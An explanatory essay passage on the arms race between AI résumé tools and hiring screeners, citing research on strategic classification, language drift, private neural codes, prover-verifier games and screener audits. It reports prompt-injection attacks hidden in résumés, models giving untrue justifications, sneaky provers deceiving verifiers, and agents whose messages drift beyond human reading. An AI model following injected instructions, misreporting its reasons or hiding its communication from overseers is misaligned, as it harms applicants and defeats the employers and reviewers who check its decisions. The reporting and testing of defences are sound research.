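In the worked example each side waits for the other, but in practice one side usually adapts faster. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that this changes where the loop ends up. Suppose a company changes its spam filter twice a year and spammers rewrite their emails every day. The spammers will have found the best reply to each filter long before the next one arrives, so the company should choose the filter that works best after they have replied. The slower side is in effect the leader, the role that strategic classification gives to the employer. If the filter instead retrains every few hours and the spammers adjust once a week, the spammers lead, and they do best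 by writing emails that make the filter lenient when it retrains on them.

Zrnic and colleagues found standard prediction problems in which both sides do at least as well when the people being judged lead. In one, people can shift their features by up to 2 units. If the decision-maker leads, people shift by the full 2, and the decision-maker's avoidable prediction error is 0.40, on a scale where ignoring the features gives 0.50. If people lead, they shift by only 1, because shifting further would make the decision-maker rely on the features less. The error falls to 0.25, and people's average predicted outcome rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

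This probably doesn't carry over to job applicants. The people in the model restrain themselves as a group, but Dana gains nothing by holding back because her résumé alone has no noticeable effect on how much an employer trusts résumés. A résumé service with a large share of the market might have a reason to hold back, but its customers could leave for a less scrupulous one. The prediction rule in this example also has no constant term, so it can't subtract a shift that everyone makes. An employer that could subtract it would lose nothing even if applicants didn't hold back.

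Employers probably adapt more slowly than applicants, because they wait months to find out how their hires perform. That makes the employer the leader, but it benefits from leading only if it plans for how applicants will respond. An employer that only refits its algorithm to last year's data ends up at the settled weight, if the weight settles at all.

### Outcomes only for the people hired

The worked example assumes that the employer learns every applicant's ability, which no employer does. An employer that hires only the top 1% by score sees outcomes only for people within a narrow range of scores. Even without gaming, the correlation of 0.71 in the whole pool would appear as about 0.30 among those hired, so an analyst might conclude that a good feature was nearly useless.

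The refitted weight is more robust than the correlation. If the score alone decided who got hired, the weight would be right on average, but with 100 hires it would typically be off by about 0.16, a large error when the true value is 0.5. If interviews also played a part, the weight would be biased. Someone hired despite a weak résumé presumably impressed the interviewer, so the low scorers who were hired are unusually able. Comparing them with the high scorers understates how useful the résumé is.

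Some screeners can be trained without data on job performance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed data from pymetrics, a company that scored applicants on how they played online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The procedure doesn't require anyone to check how rejected applicants would have done, and job performance affects the model only if the client uses it to choose those employees.

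A method like this lacks the self-correction in the worked example, which depends on the employer finding out that gamers were less able than they looked. If an employer hires people who are good at gaming its screener, then retrains the screener using them as examples of good employees, the screener will learn to select more people like them. The employer can guard against this by interviewing a few randomly chosen rejected applicants and recording how they do, although some of these interviews will look like a waste of time.

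### Many employers, one vendor

Dana sends the same résumé to many companies, so polishing it helps her at all of them. If three employers give the feature the same weight and she values a high rating from each equally, her benefit from gaming triples, she games three times as much, and the variance from gaming is nine times as large. The boundary falls from *V* = 32 to about 3.6. At *V* = 4, a single employer's weight would settle at 0.385, but the weights of all three now alternate between 1/3 and 1/6. The effect would be weaker in reality, since she can take only one of the jobs.

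The three employers' weights swing because they all refit at once, as they would if one vendor updated the product for all its clients. If they refit in turn, each employer partly offsets the others, and the weights settle at about 0.24.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, extend this result to many learners that retrain at the same time. They measure how strongly each learner's rule can move every learner's next rule, including its own, and from this calculate the largest factor by which a disturbance can keep growing with each round of retraining. If that factor is below 1, retraining always converges. Suppose a one-unit change in either of two employers' rules can move that employer's next rule by 0.6 and the other's by 0.6. Either employer would settle alone, but together the factor is 1.2, so convergence is no longer guaranteed. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that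 above 1, some systems cannot settle under any learners that see only their own data, though others may still settle.

Employers share vendors often enough for this to matter. The pymetrics data cover 156 employers and about 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022, and 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that people had to apply to 25 positions for that share to fall below 0.1%, whereas ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

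Even a score that measured ability perfectly would reject the same people repeatedly, so repeated rejection doesn't prove that a screener is bad. But when employers share a vendor that scores someone too low, they all reject that person, and none of them discovers the mistake. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines whether firms could reduce this damage by choosing interviewees strategically when their competitors have the same scores. A firm that expects to lose its top-ranked candidates to rivals has a reason to interview lower-ranked people, and it would also learn something about them.

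The vendor also stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. Applicants couldn't respond to a new model during that time, which made them slower to adapt than the vendor.

### Applicants who can't see the rule

Everyone in the worked example knows the weight. Real applicants rely on guesses and advice from career websites, and they rarely hear why they failed. This makes the loop slower and probably steadier. If applicants' estimate of the weight moves only halfway toward the true value each year, the swings at *V* = 100 die out, exactly as they do when the employer moves halfway.

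Applicants' ignorance can also hurt the employer. If applicants overestimate how much keywords matter, they will stuff their résumés with them whatever the actual weight is. Lowering the weight then does little to discourage gaming until applicants hear about the change, so the employer loses the main effect that kept its score informative.

Employers also adapt in ways other than retraining software. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that recruiters may change their criteria and HR departments their procedures once an algorithm is introduced. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, describes a loop in which candidates used AI to optimise their applications, the number of applications rose, and recruiters responded with gut checks and more AI filtering. Some recruiters had become suspicious of résumés that mirrored the posting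 too closely. Because such mirroring also raises a similarity score, it can help an applicant with the software but hurt them with a recruiter.

### More applications

The worked example also keeps the pool of applicants fixed. The recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* said that people used to ask themselves whether they were eligible before spending an evening on an application, and that AI lets them skip this step. This self-filtering gave employers information without any work on their part.

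When applying takes less effort, the shortlist can get much worse even if the screener is as accurate as before. Suppose 1,000 people apply for payroll jobs, 300 of them qualified, and the screener passes 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the rest. It passes 310 people, 77% of whom are qualified. Then applying becomes so easy that another 4,000 unqualified people apply. The same screener now passes 710 people, and only 34% of them are qualified.

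The employer can respond by raising its cutoff, which puts more pressure on honest applicants near it, or by relying more on software because nobody has time to read 710 applications. Relying more on software makes the score matter more, which increases the reward for gaming it. In the worked example, gaming had a natural stopping point because it made the employer rely on the score less. Here there is no such stopping point, because the flood of applications can make the employer rely more on the score even though it trusts the score less.

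### Simulations with two adapting sides

No simulation published by December 2026 seems to train a résumé writer and a screener against each other over repeated rounds and then check who gets hired. The closest attempts each leave out part of this process.

In several studies, only the applicants adapt, as in Erol and colleagues' system. In *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), a language model acts as a careers adviser and recommends how much effort to put into each feature of a profile, with a penalty of half the effort squared, much as in the worked example. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) puts an AI agent on each side. It pairs each of 200 real job postings with a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé, and has the two agents exchange messages for up to 12 rounds. But the candidate's agent may use only evidence from the résumé, and neither agent retrains between sessions.

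The study closest to this situation is *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026), which simulates academic hiring. Applicants either study deeply or take a shallow route, using AI to help them produce many papers. Recruiters see whether an applicant has many papers and whether they passed an interview, which people without real understanding sometimes pass by luck. Applicants and recruiters each learn by copying peers who are doing better, and occasionally try something new.

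When recruiters valued papers enough to hire for them alone, applicants learned to study shallowly and recruiters learned to ignore the interview. When papers alone weren't enough, the most promising applicants could learn to study deeply if the interview caught 90% of applicants who lacked understanding and recruiters valued understanding enough. They rarely learned to do so when the interview caught only half.

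Pal and Park also identify a trap. If nobody studies deeply, everyone who passes the interview did so by luck, so recruiters who need applicants with deep understanding hire no one, and then no applicant has a reason to study. This can happen even when both sides judge the situation correctly. The trap exists at every level of interview accuracy short of perfect, alongside better outcomes when those are possible, and no single applicant or department can get the market out of it. In ordinary hiring, a company that needs a payroll clerk will hire somebody, so it is more likely to return to referrals or chance than to leave the post empty.

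Pal and Park's most useful result for the arms race comes from a version of their model in which AI lets the strongest applicants produce a suspiciously large number of papers. Recruiters benefited from rejecting applicants with such long publication lists, and while they did so, applicants avoided producing them. Because recruiters then never saw these lists, they lost nothing by forgetting the rule, and some drifted into accepting them. Applicants discovered this, and deep study broke down. When Pal and Park barred recruiters from accepting the long lists, deep study by the strongest applicants became more common than in the version where such lists weren't possible.

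An employer's defences against gaming could decay in the same way. A check for hidden text that has caught nothing for two years looks like a waste of money, and an analyst retraining the system on clean data will see no reason to keep it. In the simulation, however, recruiters and applicants choose from a few fixed options, and nobody can fake a publication list. Neither restriction would apply to a trained résumé writer.

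## Whether applications would stop making sense to human readers

An AI résumé writer trained on a screener's scores could submit any string of words, including strings that no person would write. If those strings scored best, winning applications would become unreadable.

### Why a search for high scores might abandon English

A screener that learns from past applications picks up whatever patterns predicted the result, even if a person would not notice them. Chen and Xiao's screeners, for example, changed many verdicts when only a résumé's presentation changed. An optimiser can exploit such patterns without identifying them, because it needs only the screener's scores.

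Readable text is a tiny part of what it could try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible 300-word texts has 1,410 digits, and nearly all of them are nonsense. The best score among all texts can't be lower than the best score among readable ones, because the readable ones are included:

max *s(x)* over all texts ≥ max *s(x)* over readable texts

Some unreadable text would probably score higher than the best readable application. The screener was trained on readable applications, so its data didn't show what score nonsense should get, and some nonsense will score very well by accident. Text that a program has optimised against a model can look meaningless to people and still produce the intended output.

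There are almost certainly applications that hiring algorithms would rank highly but human readers couldn't understand. Whether applicants' AI tools would find them depends on how the tools learn. The closest evidence comes from experiments outside hiring in which several AI systems trained together.

### Private codes and language drift

Neural networks can learn to exchange messages that another network can't read. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) gave a network called Alice a random message of 16 bits (ones and zeros) and a secret key that it shared with a second network, Bob. Alice turned the message into 16 numbers. Bob tried to recover the message from the numbers and the key, and a third network, Eve, tried with the numbers alone. Training rewarded Alice and Bob when Bob recovered the message and Eve did no better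 than guessing.

Abadi and Andersen gave the networks no encryption method. In one successful run, Eve gradually learned to read part of the messages. Alice and Bob then changed their code after about 10,000 training steps, and by about 15,000 they had largely stopped Eve from reading the messages. Six of the 20 runs failed. For the other 14, the researchers stopped training Alice and Bob and trained new Eves against the finished code. The new Eves got an average of 6.1 bits wrong, where guessing would get eight wrong, so the codes leaked a little information. The researchers counted ten of the 20 runs as successes.

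In hiring, by contrast, an applicant and an employer who have never met share no secret key, and the employer has no reason to reward applications for confusing its own recruiters. Abadi and Andersen also tried a version in which only Bob had a secret key and everyone, including Eve, could see a public key derived from it. Most of those runs failed to produce lasting secrecy, and often a newly trained Eve could decrypt the messages nearly as well as Bob.

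Text can also become unreadable when nobody is trying to hide anything. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided books, hats and balls, each knowing only what the items were worth to them. A model learned to imitate these people, then practised against another model and learned from the points it won. When both models kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. The points depended only on the final deal, so wording that led to the same deal earned the same points, whether or not people could understand it.

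Lewis and colleagues mention this divergence only briefly and don't measure it. To prevent it, they kept one of the two models fixed and trained the other further on imitating people after every four updates from negotiation. The language then changed very little. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts a person's next word, rose from 5.47 to 5.86.

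When bargaining with its fixed partner, the trained model averaged 7.1 points out of 10 and the partner averaged 4.2. Against people, it averaged only 4.3, less than the 4.7 scored by the model that only imitated people. This was partly because people walked away from its hard bargaining more often. A résumé tool trained against a simulated screener could fail in a similar way, producing readable text that recruiters dislike.

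Researchers use the term "language drift" for the loss of ordinary language during this kind of training. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a 2023 review, describes it as damage to both the grammar and the meaning of a language a model had already learned. Both kinds of damage appear in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), in which a model that wrote picture captions was also rewarded for communicating successfully. Without restrictions, it produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. With a penalty for departing from its original word choices, it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical, but the researchers marked "on" as wrong.

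Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, got the best results by combining two restrictions, one that favoured likely English and one that tied the words to images. The first kind of restriction would stop a résumé tool from writing "payroll payroll payroll", but not from writing that an applicant ran payroll for 4,000 staff when she ran it for 40.

### Training that makes text clearer

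Two systems that train against each other can also produce text that people find easier to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a language model, the prover, that solved school mathematics problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. A small penalty for moving away from the original model's writing did not prevent this. According to OpenAI, where the researchers worked, people given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised ones.

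Kirchner and colleagues then added a verifier, a smaller model that estimates whether a solution is correct. In each round, they first trained the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including those from earlier provers. They then trained the prover in two roles, both of which rewarded solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. The reward was highest when such solutions were actually correct in the helpful role, or wrong in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions were added to the verifier's training data for the next round.

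Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and correct much more often. The test collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people, so the result is fairly solid for this one type of problem. Other set-ups did worse. In the table, size means the computing power used in a model's initial training.

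| What the prover's reward depended on | Verifier's size compared with the prover | How readable the solutions were |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No verifier | Much less readable than at the start |
| Role and verifier's score | 1/1,000 | About as readable as at the start |
| Role and verifier's score | 1/10,000 | Degenerate text |
| Role and verifier's score | Equal | Poor, in a flawed pilot test |
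| Verifier's score only | About 1/1,000 | No significant change over the rounds, in a flawed pilot test |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to a question about a father's age rambled about "useful concepts" and gave the answer as 385 dollars instead of 45 years. A keyword screener is even worse at judging text, so applications optimised against one are probably more likely to turn into nonsense than those optimised against a good language model. But the verifier that was the same size as the prover also did badly, which is less reassuring for a market where applicants and employers use similar models. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they couldn't rule out that poor training settings caused both failures.

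The last row is the closest to hiring, because a screener rewards a convincing claim whether or not it is true. Kirchner and colleagues trained that prover until fewer than one in five of its answers was correct, then updated the verifier and repeated the process. The verifier generally became harder to fool, but there was no good evidence that the text became clearer to people. The pilot had only ten participants, who saw solutions from earlier rounds first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The researchers also knew the correct answer to every training problem, an advantage that employers lack.

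Deceptive applications would probably look more like the sneaky solutions than the nonsense. Early sneaky solutions contained obvious mistakes. A later one worked smoothly through the cost of painting a flat, but divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25. In the same pilot, people caught fewer of the later errors. If screeners improve, the false claims that still get through may increasingly look like ordinary work history.

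Making solutions readable also reduced accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the prover trained with a verifier got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for the one rewarded only for correctness. They split the work between a solver, which finds an answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it and is penalised if it changes the answer. The solver alone got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained in a similar way to Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%. That model had no separate space to reason before writing, which may explain part of the gap. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations clearer. A résumé tool could split its work in the same way, with one step to establish what Dana did and another that is allowed to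 change only the wording.

Whether the text in these experiments stayed readable depended on whether training penalized unreadable text, not on whether the two sides competed. Alice and Bob cooperated, and their messages became unreadable to others, while the prover and verifier were partly opponents and the text became clearer. If only the result counts and the other side can adapt to any code, the wording can drift away from ordinary language. It tends to stay readable when training also rewards ordinary language, or when the writer has to convince a competent but weaker reader that is learning to tell true from false.

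*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports this. Rewarding a model only for its final answers did not ensure that an outside reader could check its reasoning. Training the model first on a few good examples made its reasoning easier to check. Adding a reward for checkable reasoning also helped, without making the answers less accurate.

### Why applications stay in ordinary language

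In hiring, unreadable text usually has a cost, because someone reads the applications that pass the screener. An applicant's chance of an interview is

P(interview) = P(passes the screener) × P(recruiter says yes, given a pass)

Suppose a meaningless string passes the automated screener 95% of the time, but no recruiter ever invites its author to an interview. If a readable résumé passes half the time and one recruiter in five then invites its author, that applicant has a 10% chance of an interview. A tool trained on which customers got interviews would therefore learn to avoid nonsense, but a tool trained only on an imitation screener would not, because its reward doesn't depend on recruiters' decisions.

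Human readers also influence applicants directly. Jobseekers in Cawley's report rewrote their CVs because they worried about how a reader would react to one that sounded like AI. Applicants can get around this pressure by adding text hidden from human readers, but only about 1% of résumés contain it.

Chatbots are trained on human text, so an applicant who asks one for 20 drafts and submits the highest-scoring one is choosing among 20 readable documents. Readability is less assured if the tool's model keeps training on scores, as the unintelligible solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' study show. But training on a machine's judgments doesn't always ruin text for people. The sales models that El and Zou trained to win over simulated customers also wrote pitches that real people preferred.

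Odd text is also easy to detect. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* measured drift by calculating how probable each message was according to a separate language model. An employer could use the same measure to penalise strange applications:

adjusted score = *s(x)* − λ*u(x)*

Here *u* is the text's improbability per word, and λ is the size of the penalty. If a normal résumé has a score of 0.80 and an improbability of 3, and a meaningless string has 0.95 and 8, the string ranks higher only when λ is below 0.03. Genuine résumés contain plenty of fragments, software names and file-conversion errors, so an employer should have a person look at the strangest files before rejecting them. The penalty also doesn't catch lies written in good English, and an optimiser that adapted to it would return to fluent text.

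A code that helped applicants would also be hard to keep exclusive, unlike Alice and Bob's, which stayed useful because Eve didn't have the key. If writing "ledger ledger" raised scores, weak applicants could copy it as easily as strong ones, and a screener retrained on job performance would eventually stop rewarding it.

Drift seems more likely in conversations between AI agents than in résumés. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, the exchange between the two sides' agents changed some decisions in each direction compared with a single reading of the résumé. Those agents did not retrain, but a vendor would recreate the conditions in which Lewis and colleagues' models drifted from human language if it supplied both agents, trained them together on successful matches and never had anyone read their messages. People could still read Dana's résumé but might not understand the conversation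 that decided her application. If the vendor were willing to pay for readability, regular training on human dialogue would probably prevent this, as it did for Lewis and colleagues' models.

### Readable documents that look alike

Cohen and colleagues found that when the newer AI models they tested rewrote résumés, the résumés became more similar to one another on average. GPT-4o added standard elements such as an opening summary and a separate education section. The researchers had asked for a generally better résumé without naming a job, so the models moved the résumés towards a common standard of a good résumé.

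In Pappalardo's simulation, where all the applicants in a pool wanted the same job, replacing or removing the unsupported content undid nearly all of the added similarity. Most of that similarity seems to have come from the résumés' claims, presumably because the tools drew on the same posting, and much less from a shared style. Style can still have some effect, since résumés also became more alike when Cohen and colleagues told their models not to add facts.

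Both findings come from experiments, but recruiters' beliefs are more consistent with them than with the fear that applications will become gibberish. Cawley (2026), in *A CV used to be a candidate's account of themselves*, reports that most recruiters no longer believe applicants write their own CVs. They could be wrong about many individual CVs, but recruiters can doubt who wrote a CV and still understand it. Xu and colleagues suggest that a screener's preference for text written by its own model could entrench one style over repeated rounds of hiring, although they did not test this.

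A recruiter can understand every résumé in such a pool and still learn little about who can do the job. Suppose 40% of the applicants for Dana's job have run a payroll. Before chatbots, 70% of them wrote a clear sentence about it, and so did 10% of the others, who were exaggerating. A recruiter who found the sentence could be 82% confident that the applicant had done the work:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.82

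Suppose instead that everyone's tool bases the résumé on the posting, and the sentence appears in 95% of the experienced applicants' résumés and 85% of the others'. By the same calculation, 43% of the applicants whose résumés include the sentence have run a payroll, barely above the 40% the recruiter would have assumed without reading anything. Omitting the sentence is still informative, because only 18% of the applicants who omit it have run a payroll, but those applicants make up just 11% of the pool. Dana would have been in that 11% if she had sent her old résumé about "office duties".

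A recruiter can't tell from a single résumé that applicants' résumés have become too similar. Each one is clear, relevant and well organised, so it passes the test for legibility. A test for sameness has to compare applicants, for example by giving a recruiter pairs of résumés and checking how often the recruiter can tell which applicant has run a payroll.

There may also be some limit to how similar résumés become. When most of them read alike, an unusual one stands out, so applicants have a reason to ask their tools for something different. But this variety helps the employer only if it reflects real differences between applicants. A chatbot could give each of 1,000 applicants a different story about fixing a payroll error, even if most of them had never run a payroll.

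## Whether anyone can say why a candidate was chosen

A recruiter may understand every résumé on a shortlist and still not know why the software picked those applicants. Suppose Dana misses the shortlist for the payroll job and asks why, and the company tells her she lacked experience. The model that scored her may be so complex that nobody at the company can summarise how it works. The company may know its criteria but keep them secret so that applicants can't game them. Or the answer may be untrue, because experience didn't affect her score.

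Employers in an arms race with applicants have a direct reason to keep their criteria secret, since applicants' tools can optimise for any published criterion. Stated reasons also become less reliable, because a trick that changes a screener's decision can change its explanation too. Gaming contributes less to the complexity of screening, as employers would use language models to read résumés even if nobody gamed them. But constant retraining makes explanations go out of date. In the earlier example where the screener's weight on a feature swung between 0.456 and 0.044, a correct explanation of one year's decisions would be wrong for the next year's.

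### Summarising a complex model

Researchers can vary the applications given to a language model and see how its score changes, though nobody can read the reasons for a score directly from the model's billions of parameters. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, this way, using data from a European freelance marketplace. They built 10,800 software developer profiles from every combination of a set of attributes, including skills, experience, daily rate and a first name that suggested gender and ethnicity. The model rated each profile's chance of being hired for each of 16 projects on a ten-point scale.

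Because the attributes varied independently, the researchers could estimate how many points each was worth.

| Difference from a well-matched developer | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the project requires | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those requested | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work, but the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the client's target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
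| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic-sounding first name | About 0 |

The sum of these points explained 90% of the variation in scores. A developer with too little experience loses 2.25 points, while one with the wrong skills and no track record loses 1.9, so the inexperienced developer will usually rank lower. A recruiter could explain that ranking in a sentence without knowing the model's parameters.

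The summary is less useful for close calls. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the unexplained 10% of the variance leaves a typical error of about 0.4 points (1.3 × √0.1), which is more than the 0.35 points separating the two developers. The profiles were also tidy and differed only in the chosen attributes. Real résumés differ in wording too, and wording alone changed many of the verdicts in Chen and Xiao's experiment. A points table would therefore probably explain a real screener's behaviour less well.

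The points also varied with the applicant. Among otherwise perfectly matched developers, an Arabic-sounding name lowered the score by 0.026 points, but inexperience lowered it by 0.071 points less for people with such names. These differences are tiny, but a table of average effects would not show them. When the researchers had the model rank developers side by side instead of scoring them one at a time, it relied more on skills and on demographic characteristics. An accurate account of how a model scores people may therefore not accurately describe how it ranks them.

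### How the format changes the decision

*Can AI Judge You?*, an audit by Roy, Majumdar and Deb (November 2026), tested the effect of the format more systematically. The researchers made up 210 résumés for 14 roles in IT, law, healthcare operations, medicine and education. Each role had a baseline résumé with exactly the required qualifications and 14 variants that either lacked one to three of those qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. When experts compared the résumés, they agreed with the intended order in about 80% of their judgments.

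Four open-weight models judged the résumés in six formats: a shortlist-or-reject decision, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four. The table shows for how many of the 14 roles a model's average judgment became less favorable after a résumé lost three required qualifications.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
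|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For one software job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted it every time. Scores out of 100 look clearly better than yes/no decisions at reflecting missing qualifications, although the test favours scores a little because any fall in the average counted, even one too small to change a yes/no decision.

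The same score also means different things from different models. When Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best reproduced each model's shortlist decisions, they got 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two. Nemotron would therefore usually shortlist a candidate it scored at 60, while DeepSeek would usually reject one it gave the same score. Telling Dana that she scored 60 explains very little unless the employer also tells her how it uses that score.

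When comparing two résumés, all four models were more likely to pick the stronger one if it came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek picked it less than half the time when it came first. Some applicants would therefore be rejected because the software read their résumé first, and no recruiter would think to give that as the reason. An employer can catch these cases by running each comparison in both orders and sending the pair to a person if the result changes.

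The checklist looks like the best format for explaining a decision because it records which qualifications the résumé shows, but its precise explanations can be wrong. All four models reliably detected added qualifications but were less reliable at detecting missing ones, with rates ranging from 26% for MiniMax to 87% for DeepSeek.

### Reasons that don't fit the decision

Sometimes there is no good reason for a screener's choice. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. The models chose the better applicant between 44% and 93% of the time when the difference was one qualification, and the best models did so 98% or 99% of the time when it was three.

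Most of the errors were refusals to choose, which do less harm than picking the weaker applicant if a person then reviews the pair. The newer and larger models generally did better, so the best models of late 2026 probably make fewer of these mistakes. But real résumés seem harder to judge than made-up ones. With anonymised résumés from Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average.

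Castleman and colleagues also gave the models pairs of résumés with identical qualifications but different signs of race or gender, where the right answer was to choose neither. Most of the models still picked someone in more than 10% of these pairs. Some of their justifications were untrue, such as "better formatting" when both résumés had similar formatting.

An arms race probably does most to make selection opaque by making it hard to say why one candidate was chosen over another. If applicants' tools all draw on the same posting, more résumés will list the same qualifications, and a screener that has to fill ten places will choose among applicants with no good reason to prefer one over another. A language model can still write a plausible reason for each choice. It would be more honest to report a tie and let a recruiter or a lottery break it.

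Applicants can also corrupt a screener's reasons by putting instructions in their résumés. Roy and colleagues tested this with instructions such as a claim that a manager had already approved the candidate. They report that the models followed such instructions about 96% of the time without protection and less than 6% with better controls. The controls warned the model that the résumé was evidence, not a source of instructions, and marked which text came from the applicant. One marking method replaced every space in the résumé with a symbol, so that even a short phrase was recognisable as the applicant's.

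GPT-OSS followed none of the instructions once it had the warning, and marking the text made MiniMax and DeepSeek much less likely to follow them. But Nemotron kept following them even with both protections, so an employer can't assume that a protection that worked on someone else's screener will work on its own.

People inside the company can cause the same problem. When a user without the authority to waive a requirement told the software to waive it and shortlist someone, the models complied 65% of the time. Explicit rules about who could make such requests cut this to 6%, and also marking the user's text cut it to about 1%. Some waivers are legitimate, but the record should show that a manager waived the requirement, or a later reader may think the applicant met it.

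Roy and colleagues then compared the models' justifications before and after attempted manipulation in 2,191 cases where the original decision went against what the manipulator wanted.

| Result of the attempt | Cases | New problems in the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Decision reversed | 93 | 93 |
| Decision unchanged | 2,098 | 8 |

In one reversal, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" and rewrote its explanation to match. A recruiter would find nothing wrong in the explanation and would have to check the résumé to discover the problem.

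Roy and colleagues write that decisions and justifications often diverge, but nearly all the new problems here came from successful manipulation. When the decision held, the justification almost always held too. The count leaves out mistakes already in the original assessment, such as a missing qualification the model had overlooked. It also measures only whether the reasons fit the résumé and the rules, and a reason can fit both without having played any part in the model's decision.

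Invented qualifications cause a different problem, because an explanation can accurately describe why the screener chose an applicant and still cite a qualification she doesn't have. If her chatbot adds a payroll certificate she never earned, the screener may correctly list that certificate as the reason it chose her. Unsupported claims are far more common than hidden instructions, so they may well spoil explanations more often.

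### Secrecy and the price of opacity

If a company announces that its software looks for payroll experience, Dana knows to replace "office duties" with something more specific, but an applicant who has never run a payroll also knows to invent that experience. If the company keeps the criterion secret, neither of them learns it, but anyone with a friend in the recruitment team or a good paid adviser has an advantage.

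Outsiders can also work out secret rules. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) reports that a crowdsourced project in Germany collected people's data to reverse-engineer the SCHUFA credit score. A résumé service with thousands of customers could do much the same with employers' decisions.

Ghalme and colleagues measure what secrecy costs the decision-maker:

price of opacity = error rate when the rule is secret − error rate when it is public

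The employer uses the same rule, already adjusted for gaming, whether the rule is public or secret. Applicants respond to the true rule if they can see it and otherwise to their best guess.

The earlier example had one applicant at each score from 1 to 100. The employer wanted those at 50 or above and set the bar at 52 to allow for two points of gaming. The table shows what happens when applicants misjudge that bar.

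| Where applicants think the bar is | Who games | Qualified applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 52 (the rule is public) | Those at 50 and 51 | None |
| 51 | Those at 49 and 50 | Those at 50 and 51 |
| 53 | Those at 51 and 52 | The one at 50 |

If applicants guess that the cutoff is 51, the price of opacity is two percentage points. Their guess is wrong about only one score, but it also misleads the applicant at 50, who games their score up to 51 and stops there.

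Better tools can make a small misunderstanding much more harmful. Suppose applicants find it worthwhile to game their scores by up to 20 points, so the employer has to set the bar at 70. If applicants think the bar is 69, every qualified applicant with a true score from 50 to 69 fails. The price of opacity is now 20 percentage points, even though the guess is still only one point off.

The real harm is probably much smaller, because that calculation assumes applicants stop at exactly the score they think they need. Someone with a chatbot can easily aim a bit higher to be safe. If everyone aimed for 71, only the applicant at 50 would be wrongly rejected, though people already at 70 would do unnecessary work.

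Ghalme and colleagues prove that keeping a rule secret raises its error rate whenever secrecy changes the outcome for more than twice the share of people the public rule gets wrong. In their model, everyone whose outcome changes would have been accepted under the public rule and is rejected under the secret one. Suppose this happens to 12% of applicants, and the public rule would have been wrong about 5% of all applicants. At most 5 of those 12 percentage points were mistaken acceptances, which secrecy corrects. The other 7 or more are new mistakes, so the error rate rises by at least 2 percentage points.

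The researchers also ran a simulation with 20,222 records from Prosper, an online lending platform, using the platform's risk scores to define which borrowers were creditworthy. Each simulated borrower tried to work out the lending rule from a sample of other people's results. The price of opacity was about nine percentage points when the samples were small, and still about four points when each borrower had seen 4,096 results, far more than a jobseeker is likely to see.

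Secrecy harmed creditworthy borrowers with little information the most. With small samples, the secret rule turned down roughly half of those whom a public rule would have approved. The platform's records also included a social network, which let the researchers trace how borrowers might learn from their contacts. One borrower would have got a loan if she had left her application unchanged, but almost everyone she could learn from had been refused. She drew the wrong conclusion, changed her application and was refused too.

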